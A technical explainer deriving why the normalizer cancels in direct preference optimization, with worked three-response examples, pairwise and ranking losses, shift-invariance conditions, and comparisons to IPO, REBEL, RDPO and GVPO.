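# How the partition function cancels in direct preference optimization

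## The reward-maximization objective and its normalizer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO pursues the same goal without the scoring network. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

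DPO and RLHF share an objective that has an exact solution, but the formula for that solution contains a sum over every response the model could write, which nobody can compute. This sum is called the partition function, or normalizer, and it comes from the way the objective is set up. DPO relies on the fact that the sum has the same value for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels out of any calculation that uses only the difference in reward between two of them.

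### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model reads a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any given prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. In reinforcement learning, π is called the policy.

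A reward function r(x,y) gives each response y to a prompt x a number, higher for better responses. In RLHF, the number comes from a reward model, a network that developers fit to human choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, trained a reward model on the picks, and then adjusted the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Later RLHF work has mostly followed the same method.

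Maximizing expected reward alone works badly because the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models also contain errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies adding a penalty by the risk that the policy will exploit them.

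The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. The ratio inside it is the number of times more probable a response is under π than under π_ref, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the responses that π produces. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. With a positive coefficient β to set the strength of the penalty, the objective is to find the policy that maximizes

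E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ]

where E_x is the average over prompts. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, and a small β lets it chase reward.

### Solving for the best policy

Suppose that π may be any probability distribution at all for each prompt. Then the best policy overall is simply the best policy for each prompt taken separately, so it is enough to fix one x. Write J(π) for the expression inside the outer brackets. Both of its terms are averages over responses from π, and they combine into one:

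J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) { r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }

Now take −β outside the braces and write r(x,y)/β as the logarithm of its own exponential. The two logarithms merge:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log{ π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

This looks almost like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to one. Their sum is the normalizer:

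Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) turns the denominator into a proper distribution, which will turn out to be the optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The old denominator equals Z(x) π*(y|x), so each logarithm in the sum splits into log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)] − log Z(x). The second part is the same for every y, and the weights π(y|x) sum to one, so it comes out of the sum whole:

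J(π) = −β [ KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x) ]

Maximizing J therefore means minimizing the bracket, which consists of the KL term and −log Z(x). In one printed version of the appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, Equation 14 has +Z(x) instead of −log Z(x), a misprint corrected in the revised version. The misprint doesn't affect the choice of policy, since neither expression depends on π, but using it to calculate the objective would give the wrong value.

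What remains is to minimize KL(π‖π*), and Gibbs' inequality settles that: a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The proof needs one fact about logarithms, that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = π*(y|x)/π(y|x) and average over π:

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π*(y|x)/π(y|x)] ≤ Σ_y π(y|x) [π*(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

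So the unique best policy is π*. The derivation assumes that π_ref gives every response some positive probability, which holds for standard language models.

The result is older than DPO. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved it by the same route and noted that the 2019 paper on human preferences had mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it. Their proof also covers a real network, which may be unable to represent π* exactly. For such a network, maximizing the objective still means minimizing KL(π‖π*) over the policies it can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) presents the same algebra as an equivalence with Bayesian inference, in which π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Z(x) is then the denominator of Bayes' rule.

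### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for π* runs from a reward to a policy. DPO uses it in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio reward, also called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses more probable under π* than under π_ref, and negative for those less probable. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response.

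For example, suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 4 (about 0, 0.69 and 1.39).

| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r/β) | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | Log-ratio reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −ln 2 |
| B | 0.25 | ln 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
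| C | 0.25 | ln 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | ln 2 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 2, and dividing each entry by 2 gives π*. The probability of the best response, C, doubles, and that of the worst, A, halves. Adding β log Z = ln 2 to each entry in the last column recovers the rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4, as the inverted formula requires.

β controls how sharp this reweighting is. With β = 0.5 and the same rewards, the exponentials become 1, 4 and 16, Z rises to 5.5, and the optimal probability of C goes from 0.5 to about 0.73.

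### What the normalizer measures

Z(x) enters the derivation as a bookkeeping device, but its logarithm has a meaning of its own. At the optimum the KL term in J(π) = −β[KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x)] vanishes, which leaves

J(π*) = β log Z(x)

The highest value of the objective that any policy can attain on that prompt is β log Z(x), and any policy π falls short of it by exactly β KL(π‖π*). In the example, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693.

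| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | Objective | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π_ref (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.173 |
| All on C (0, 0, 1) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Equal thirds | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.637 | 0.057 |
| π* (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.866 | 0.173 | 0.693 | 0 |

Always answering C earns the most reward of the four, but the penalty cancels all of it, so the policy scores lower on the objective than the reference model.

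Rafailov and colleagues describe β log Z(x) as the soft value function of the reference policy. The term "soft" fits because the quantity always lies between the average reward under π_ref (0.520 here) and the highest reward (1.386). It moves toward the average as β grows and toward the maximum as β shrinks.

The quantity β log Z(x) is also a threshold. According to the inverted formula, the log-ratio reward equals r(x,y) − β log Z(x), so training to the optimum raises a response's probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). B's reward of 0.693 is higher than the reference model's average, but its probability stays at 0.25 because its reward exactly equals the threshold.

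### Why nobody could compute it

With only three possible responses, Z can be computed in one line, but a real language model has as many possible responses as there are token sequences. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) uses a formula of the same form, which multiplies a language model's probabilities by an exponential and divides by a normalizer that depends on the opening text. The experiments used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generated 40 tokens at a time, so the normalizer is a sum of 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸, for a passage of perhaps two sentences.

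In RLHF, each of those terms would require evaluating both π_ref and the reward model. When the reward model scores only finished responses, there is no general way to split the sum token by token. Each new prompt also needs a new sum. The training method in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) has to draw a separate batch of samples for each context to estimate the normalizer, the one term that remains hard to evaluate.

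The log-ratio term in the inverted formula takes a fraction of a second to compute, while the normalizer term is infeasible to compute. One pass of the model over a given response gives the probability of each token, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to log π(y|x). A second pass with the reference model gives log π_ref(y|x).

That gap blocked the obvious ways of using the formula. One was to generate responses from π* directly, without training. Without Z(x), the probability of any given response is unknown. Even knowing Z(x) would not be enough, because, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) observe in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, a distribution in this form can be used to score finished texts but lacks the token-by-token structure needed to produce them. Another was to fit a policy so that the right-hand side of the inverted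 formula matched the known rewards of a set of responses, which requires the value of Z(x) at every prompt in the data. Rafailov and colleagues say the formula was hard to use in practice because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still describes the normalizer as intractable.

RLHF was still possible because reinforcement learning can approach π* without evaluating the formula. Go and colleagues show that log Z appears in the training gradient only as a constant multiplied by the average gradient of log π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Before 2023, developers therefore had an exact expression for the policy they wanted but still had to search for it by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the network.

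### Two models of preference

Human comparisons do not come with rewards attached. A labeler says only that one response is better than another, and turning such choices into information about r takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

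where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a large gap means near-certainty. In the example, people would prefer C to A with probability 4/5, and B to A with probability 2/3. They would also prefer C to B with probability 2/3, because the reward gap between C and B is the same as the gap between B and A. To train a reward model on such data, developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

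Some datasets contain rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to these by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favorite from the full set with probability proportional to exp(reward), sets it aside, picks the next from what is left, and continues until nothing remains. If y₁ is the response in first place, y₂ the one in second place, and so on down to y_K, the probability of the whole ranking is

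p(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_k exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x,y_j))

where k runs from 1 to K and the sum in each denominator covers only the responses not yet placed. For the ranking C, B, A the factors are 4/7, 2/3 and 1, which multiply to 8/21, or about 0.38. With only two responses the last factor is again 1, and the first is the Bradley–Terry formula.

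## How the normalizer cancels in pairwise and ranking losses

Substituting the inverted formula for each reward in the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model cancels the β log Z(x) term exactly and leaves a loss for training the policy directly on comparisons.

### Cancellation for a pair

Take two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x. Let r be the reward behind the labelers' choices and π* the best policy for that reward. The inverted formula gives

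r(x,y₁) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log Z(x)

r(x,y₂) = β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same in both lines, because Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log Z(x)

and the last two terms add up to zero. The Bradley–Terry probability is the logistic function of this difference, so

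p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The cancellation is exact. It requires that both responses answer the same prompt and that both log-ratios use the same β and reference policy.

The cancellation can also be written with fractions, a form that carries over to rankings. Let ρ(y) stand for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Taking the exponential of the inverted formula gives exp(r(x,y)) = Z(x)^β ρ(y)^β, and the Bradley–Terry fraction becomes

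p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Z(x)^β ρ(y₁)^β / [Z(x)^β ρ(y₁)^β + Z(x)^β ρ(y₂)^β] = ρ(y₁)^β / [ρ(y₁)^β + ρ(y₂)^β]

We can check this with the three-response example from the previous section, where β = 1 and Z = 2. The exponentials of the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4. Their log-ratios are −ln 2, 0 and ln 2, whose exponentials are 1/2, 1 and 2, the same values divided by Z.

| Outcome | From the rewards | From the log-ratios | Probability |
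| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C beats B | 4 / (4 + 2) | 2 / (2 + 1) | 2/3 |
| C beats A | 4 / (4 + 1) | 2 / (2 + 1/2) | 4/5 |
| B beats A | 2 / (2 + 1) | 1 / (1 + 1/2) | 2/3 |

Setting β = 1 hides the exponent on Z. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy is 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and Z is 5.5. The ratios ρ for B and C are 8/11 and 32/11, and their square roots are in the proportion 1 to 2, so C again beats B with probability 2/3. Changing β changes the optimal policy but not the human preferences it implies.

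### The DPO loss and its gradient

The formula above contains π*, which nobody has. DPO puts the network being trained, π_θ, in its place, where θ stands for the network's weights. Write the log-ratio reward of this network as

s_θ(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

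L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( s_θ(x,y_w) − s_θ(x,y_l) ) ]

where E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset.

This has the same form as the loss for training a reward model in RLHF, with s_θ in place of the separate scoring network. The substitution makes sense because any policy is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives this result from the KL-penalized objective. Fitting s_θ to the comparisons therefore also yields the matching policy, with no reinforcement learning afterward.

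Each comparison takes four log-probabilities, two from π_θ and two from the frozen π_ref. At the start of training the two policies are usually identical, so all log-ratios are zero and every comparison has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

To find the gradient, write u for the margin s_θ(x,y_w) − s_θ(x,y_l). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference policy does not depend on θ, so the gradient of u is β times the difference between two log-probability gradients. Together these give

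∇L_DPO = −β E{ σ(−u) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ] }

A training step moves against this gradient, so it combines ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) with weight βσ(−u) and ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) with weight −βσ(−u). Because these weights sum to zero, a term shared by both rewards does not affect the update.

The factor σ(−u) is the probability the current policy assigns to the opposite choice. It starts at 1/2, falls to 1/5 once the policy favors the preferred response by four to one, and rises to 4/5 if the policy favors the rejected response by the same odds. Training therefore gives more weight to the comparisons the policy gets wrong.

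This weighting also determines where training settles when labelers disagree. In the example, two thirds of people prefer C to B. Suppose the policy currently implies a probability q for that choice. Labels for C raise the margin with weight 1 − q and labels for B lower it with weight q, so the average push, leaving out β, is

(2/3)(1 − q) − (1/3)q = 2/3 − q

It vanishes at q = 2/3. The margin there is ln 2, the true difference in reward.

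Rafailov and colleagues also tried an update without the factor σ(−u), which raised log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowered log π_θ(y_l|x). On summarization prompts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when". With a constant weight, the update can keep lowering the log-probability of a rejected response without limit.

### Rankings of several responses

For rankings, let y_k be the response in position k. The Plackett–Luce probability of choosing it at stage k, from the responses not yet placed, is

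exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x,y_j)) = Z(x)^β ρ(y_k)^β / [ Z(x)^β Σ_{j≥k} ρ(y_j)^β ] = ρ(y_k)^β / Σ_{j≥k} ρ(y_j)^β

Every term in the denominator contains the factor Z(x)^β, so the factor comes out of the sum and cancels with the same factor in the numerator. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows this step, with Z(x) beside every policy probability in one line and absent from the next. In the derivation in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), the factor also cancels at every stage of the product.

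Z(x) cancels, but the Plackett–Luce denominators stay in the loss. These denominators take little compute because they sum over only the handful of responses that a person ranked, with fewer terms at each stage. Z(x) sums over every response that the model could write, and its value is the same at each stage.

Replacing π* with π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives the ranking version of the DPO loss:

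L_PL(θ) = −E[ Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log( exp(s_θ(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(s_θ(x,y_j)) ) ]

The sum stops at K − 1 because no other responses remain to compare with the last one, so its factor is one. With K = 2, the only remaining factor is exp(s_θ(x,y₁)) / [exp(s_θ(x,y₁)) + exp(s_θ(x,y₂))]. This equals σ(s_θ(x,y₁) − s_θ(x,y₂)), so the ranking loss reduces to the pairwise loss.

In the example, the rewards gave the ranking C, B, A a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The log-ratios give the same probability, since the first stage is 2/(2 + 1 + 1/2) = 4/7 and the second is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

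Some labelers pick only a favorite and leave the rest unordered, as in the 2019 experiments where people chose the best of four responses. The first stage alone covers that case:

p(y₁ is best | x) = exp(s_θ(x,y₁)) / Σ_{j=1}^{K} exp(s_θ(x,y_j))

*STAIF* (2026) uses this formula to compare one good response with several bad ones. The formula is consistent with the full model. In the example, C comes first in the rankings C, B, A and C, A, B, which have probabilities 8/21 and 4/21. These add up to 4/7, the probability of choosing C at the first stage. Yamashita and colleagues extend the idea to any incomplete ordering by adding the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. None of those probabilities contains Z(x), so their sum doesn't either.

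### A ranking loss is not a sum of pair losses

A ranking of K responses also implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and a developer can sum the ordinary DPO loss over them. In their movie-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each opening, which gave six pairs. The normalizer cancels from each pair and so from the total, though the total differs from the Plackett–Luce loss.

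Adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For the ranking C, B, A, the three pairwise probabilities multiply to 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 16/45, or about 0.36, while Plackett–Luce gives 8/21, or about 0.38. The product treats the comparisons as independent, so it assigns some probability to results that no ranking can produce, such as C beating B, B beating A, and A beating C. The two possible cycles have a combined probability of 8/45.

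The two losses also lead to different updates. For three ranked responses at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, a training step gives their log-probability gradients these weights, in units of β:

| Position in the ranking | Ranking loss | Sum over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +2/3 | +1 |
| Second | +1/6 | 0 |
| Third | −5/6 | −1 |

Both columns sum to zero. In the sum over pairs, the middle response's win and defeat cancel. In the ranking loss, its defeat at the first stage subtracts 1/3 and its win at the second adds 1/2.

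Yamashita and colleagues prove that under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another, regardless of where the others rank, is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. With unlimited data from people who rank as this model describes, the same reward differences therefore minimize both the pairwise and ranking losses, so the choice between them would not matter. Any practical advantage of one loss has to come from limited data, from people who rank in some other way, or from how training proceeds.

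Experiments on this question are easy to misread because many change the data along with the loss. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) implements several versions of DPO for ranked data, including one that compares only the top and bottom responses, one that uses all pairs, and the Plackett–Luce version. The first ignores every response between the top and bottom.

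*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a Plackett–Luce method with DPO on the top and bottom responses, using eight responses per prompt. The ranking method scored higher on grade-school math problems (88.8% against 87.1%) and slightly lower on a harder set (82.3% against 82.7%). *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) gave its DPO baseline only the top two captions from each ranking. People preferred the ranking-trained model's captions 56% of the time, but with a sample of only 100 videos, that margin could easily be due to chance.

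Yamashita and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which models wrote programs and each program was checked against several tests. One program ranked above another if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more. This rule leaves some pairs unordered, so their ranking loss sums over all compatible rankings. The baseline applied the DPO loss to every ordered pair. Both methods used the same comparison rule and eight new responses per prompt. The researchers also trained models to follow instructions with several checkable constraints, using the datasets IFM5 and MulDimIF. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which a response met every requirement, as a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

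| Task and model size | Ranking loss | DPO on all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short Python programs, 0.6 billion parameters | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 39.7 ± 2.3 |
| Short Python programs, 4 billion | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
| Instructions (IFM5), 4 billion | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 61.0 ± 0.6 |
| Instructions (MulDimIF), 4 billion | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |

The ranking loss did better each time, but the gap is large only for the small model on programming, and the IFM5 result is nearly a tie. The policies being trained generated the responses, so the two methods had different data after the first update. The results therefore compare two training procedures, not two losses on one fixed dataset.

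In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a fixed set of rankings of four responses each. Their full system predicted which of two responses ranked higher with 75.0% accuracy, which fell to 71.6% when they replaced Plackett–Luce with Bradley–Terry on pairs. The standard deviations over three runs were 2.9 and 2.7 points, so the ranges overlap. The system also trains a mixture of several ranking models, so these results are only indirect evidence about ordinary DPO.

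An earlier comparison, *LiPO* (2024), found that the Plackett–Luce loss did no better than the pairwise one. The paper's explanation is that the Plackett–Luce loss enforces the exact order of a list but ignores how much better one response is than the next. Together, the results suggest that ranking losses have a modest advantage in some settings, but none of them supports a general rule.

### Cancellation does not mean that Z(x) equals one

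Because Z(x) cancels, the likelihood of the comparisons does not depend on its value, and Z(x) does not have to equal one. In the example, Z is 2, and the log-ratios still gave every probability correctly.

If all three rewards in the example rise by 5, Z goes from 2 to 2e⁵, or about 297. The best policy, the log-ratios, and the probability of every comparison and ranking stay the same. Whether Z is 2 or 297 therefore could not be determined from any dataset of comparisons or rankings, however large. In general, adding C(x) to the reward of every response multiplies Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β).

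The misreading probably grew out of a true statement about a different reward. Treat the log-ratio s_θ itself as the reward, and compute the normalizer that belongs to it:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(s_θ(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

Rafailov and colleagues use this equation to identify which reward DPO selects among those that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. The equation holds for every π_θ, even an untrained copy of the reference policy, because probabilities sum to one. We therefore can't use it to infer the normalizer of the reward behind people's choices. In the example, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 with the log-ratios, but 2 with the true rewards.

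## The condition a loss must meet for the normalizer to cancel

The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to x. The normalizer therefore cancels in any loss that doesn't change when the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. The pairwise and ranking losses have this property, as do many others, including some unrelated to the Bradley–Terry model.

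### Shift invariance and zero-sum weights

Let a loss L depend on the rewards r₁, …, r_K of K responses to one prompt. The condition is

L(r₁ + f, …, r_K + f) = L(r₁, …, r_K) for every number f

where f may differ from prompt to prompt. Setting f = −β log Z(x) turns every reward into its log-ratio reward without changing the loss, so nobody needs to know Z(x). The equation has to hold for every f because Z(x) can be any positive number.

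Setting f = −r₁ instead turns the right-hand side into L(0, r₂ − r₁, …, r_K − r₁), so a shift-invariant loss depends only on reward differences.

For a weighted sum of rewards, the condition becomes a simple test on the weights:

Σ_i w_i (r_i + f) = Σ_i w_i r_i + f Σ_i w_i

The last term vanishes for every f only if the weights add to zero. The same test works for any smooth loss if we use its derivatives with respect to the rewards as the weights. As f increases, the loss changes at the rate Σ_i ∂L/∂r_i, so the loss is shift-invariant exactly when this sum is zero at all values of the rewards. This is why the update weights for pairs and rankings in the previous section summed to zero.

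The normalizer cancels only if adding the same number to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, and not every comparison of two responses meets this condition. Suppose the probability of choosing a response were proportional to its reward, with no exponential. Rewards of 2 and 1 would give the better response a probability of 2/3. Adding 5 to both rewards would lower that probability to 7/(7+6), or about 0.54, so a loss built on this rule would still contain the normalizer.

 

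### Losses on a single reward difference

As before, u is the margin s_θ(x,y_w) − s_θ(x,y_l). Any function of u meets the condition. The table compares four such functions at u = ln 4, the margin between C and A under the optimal policy in the running example with β = 1.

| Loss | Formula | Value at u = ln 4 | Slope at u = ln 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(u) | 0.22 | −0.20 |
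| Probit | −log Φ(u) | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1/2)² | 0.79 | +1.77 |

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function if errors of judgment follow a bell curve. A negative slope means that training widens the margin further. At this margin, the logistic and probit losses still widen it, the hinge loss leaves it unchanged, and the squared loss narrows it, but none of the four contains the normalizer.

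Identity-mapping preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, write it as the squared difference between u/β and 1/(2β), which differs from the table's version only by a factor of β². If a fraction p of labelers prefers one response, the average loss is smallest at u = p − 1/2. In the example, two thirds of people prefer C to B, so IPO's loss is smallest at a margin of 1/6, while DPO's is smallest at ln 2, the true reward difference. Cancellation therefore doesn't guarantee that a loss recovers the Bradley–Terry rewards.

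Labelers sometimes declare a draw. Davidson's model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by giving the draw a strength of its own. With e₁ = exp(r₁), e₂ = exp(r₂) and a coefficient ν for how common draws are,

p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = e₁ / [e₁ + e₂ + ν√(e₁e₂)]

p(draw) = ν√(e₁e₂) / [e₁ + e₂ + ν√(e₁e₂)]

Shifting both rewards by the same amount multiplies e₁, e₂ and √(e₁e₂) by the same factor, which cancels in the winning probability. With ν = 1, the probability that C beats B is 4/(4 + 2 + √8), or about 0.45, when computed from the rewards. The log-ratios give the same value, 2/(2 + 1 + √2).

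The normalizer does not cancel if the loss includes a "both are bad" option with a fixed strength. With a strength of 1, the rewards give C a probability of 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7, but the log-ratios give 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2. The normalizer matters here because this option compares the two responses with an outside standard, not just with each other as a draw does.

### Adding scores to the comparison

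REBEL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2024, uses pairs of responses that already have scores R₁ and R₂. It fits the policy by least squares:

{ [s_θ(x,y₁) − s_θ(x,y₂)] − (R₁ − R₂) }²

with the policy from the previous round as the reference. Both brackets contain differences, so two kinds of shift drop out: the normalizer, and any error a grader makes equally on all responses to a prompt.

Viano and colleagues combine score differences with human choices. Let G be the rating gap, the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's. Their method RDPO adds the ratings, multiplied by β/β₁, to the reward in the KL-penalized objective. Solving for the original reward and taking the difference gives the loss

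−log σ( u − (β/β₁)G )

A smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. The loss now asks for a wider margin when the gap is large. A variant, ML-RDPO, treats the gap as a noisy measurement of the reward difference, with variance V, and adds a regression term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(u) + (G − u)²/(2V)

The loss's two terms can use different pairs, so a developer can combine a set of choices with a separate set of ratings.

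The gaps help show how much better one response is than another, which comparisons reveal little about once one response wins nearly every time. The error bound for DPO that Viano and colleagues cite grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, but the bounds for RDPO and ML-RDPO don't when the gaps are accurate. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of methods that used only choices or only ratings.

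### Group variance policy optimization

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, start from the zero-sum condition and build a loss for any number of scored responses. Group variance policy optimization (GVPO) samples k responses to a prompt. Let R_i be the score of response i and s_i its log-ratio reward, and let R̄ and s̄ be the averages over the group. The loss for one prompt is

L = ½ Σ_i [ (s_i − s̄) − (R_i − R̄) ]²

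The full reward implied by the policy is s_i + β log Z(x), and its group average is s̄ + β log Z(x). Subtracting the average from each reward, which is called centring, removes the normalizer.

To find the gradient, write e_i for the expression in square brackets. Both of its parts are deviations from an average, so the e_i add to zero, and

∇L = Σ_i e_i (∇s_i − ∇s̄) = Σ_i e_i ∇s_i = β Σ_i e_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

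A training step moves against this gradient and gives response i the weight

w_i = β[ (R_i − R̄) − (s_i − s̄) ]

The weights sum to zero, and each contains only centred quantities. Both properties matter, because we would still need the value of Z(x) to compute zero-sum weights that depended on it.

In the running example, A, B and C have scores 0, ln 2 and ln 4, which average ln 2. At the start of training all log-ratios are zero, so the weights are −ln 2, 0 and ln 2. At the optimal policy the log-ratio rewards are also −ln 2, 0 and ln 2, so every weight is zero and training stops. With only two responses, each deviation from the average is half the difference between the two values, and the GVPO loss is one quarter of REBEL's.

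Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy π* is the only policy that minimizes the average loss. The loss can't be negative, and it is zero at π*. Conversely, if it is zero for some policy π_θ, then s_θ(x,y) − R(x,y) has the same value c(x) for every response that sampling can produce. Rearranging gives

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) exp(c(x)/β)

which is π*(y|x) times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Both policies sum to one, so the factor must be one.

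The last step requires the sampling distribution to give positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. This coverage condition doesn't require sampling from the policy in training, so old responses remain usable. If sampling produced only B and C, a policy that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would have zero loss because C is still twice as probable as B, even though the optimal probability of A is 0.25.

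Language models normally meet the condition because they give every token some probability. Still, the theorem concerns an average over unlimited samples, while the main experiments drew five responses per prompt. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent π*. A loss can have one best policy and still have poor local minima in the network's weights, so uniqueness doesn't rule out such minima or guarantee convergence, contrary to the 2025 paper's argument. The extended version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), instead describes the unique optimum as a well-defined target.

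The main experiments compared GVPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also scores responses relative to their group, by training models on competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Test | GRPO, 7 billion | GVPO, 7 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion | GVPO, 1.5 billion |
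| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 14.8 | 20.7 | 13.6 ± 1.1 | 15.6 ± 1.1 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 62.7 | 44.3 ± 2.2 | 45.8 ± 2.1 |
| MATH500 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 76.3 ± 1.4 | 77.4 ± 1.0 |
| Minerva | 41.2 | 46.0 | 35.4 ± 1.0 | 36.0 ± 1.2 |
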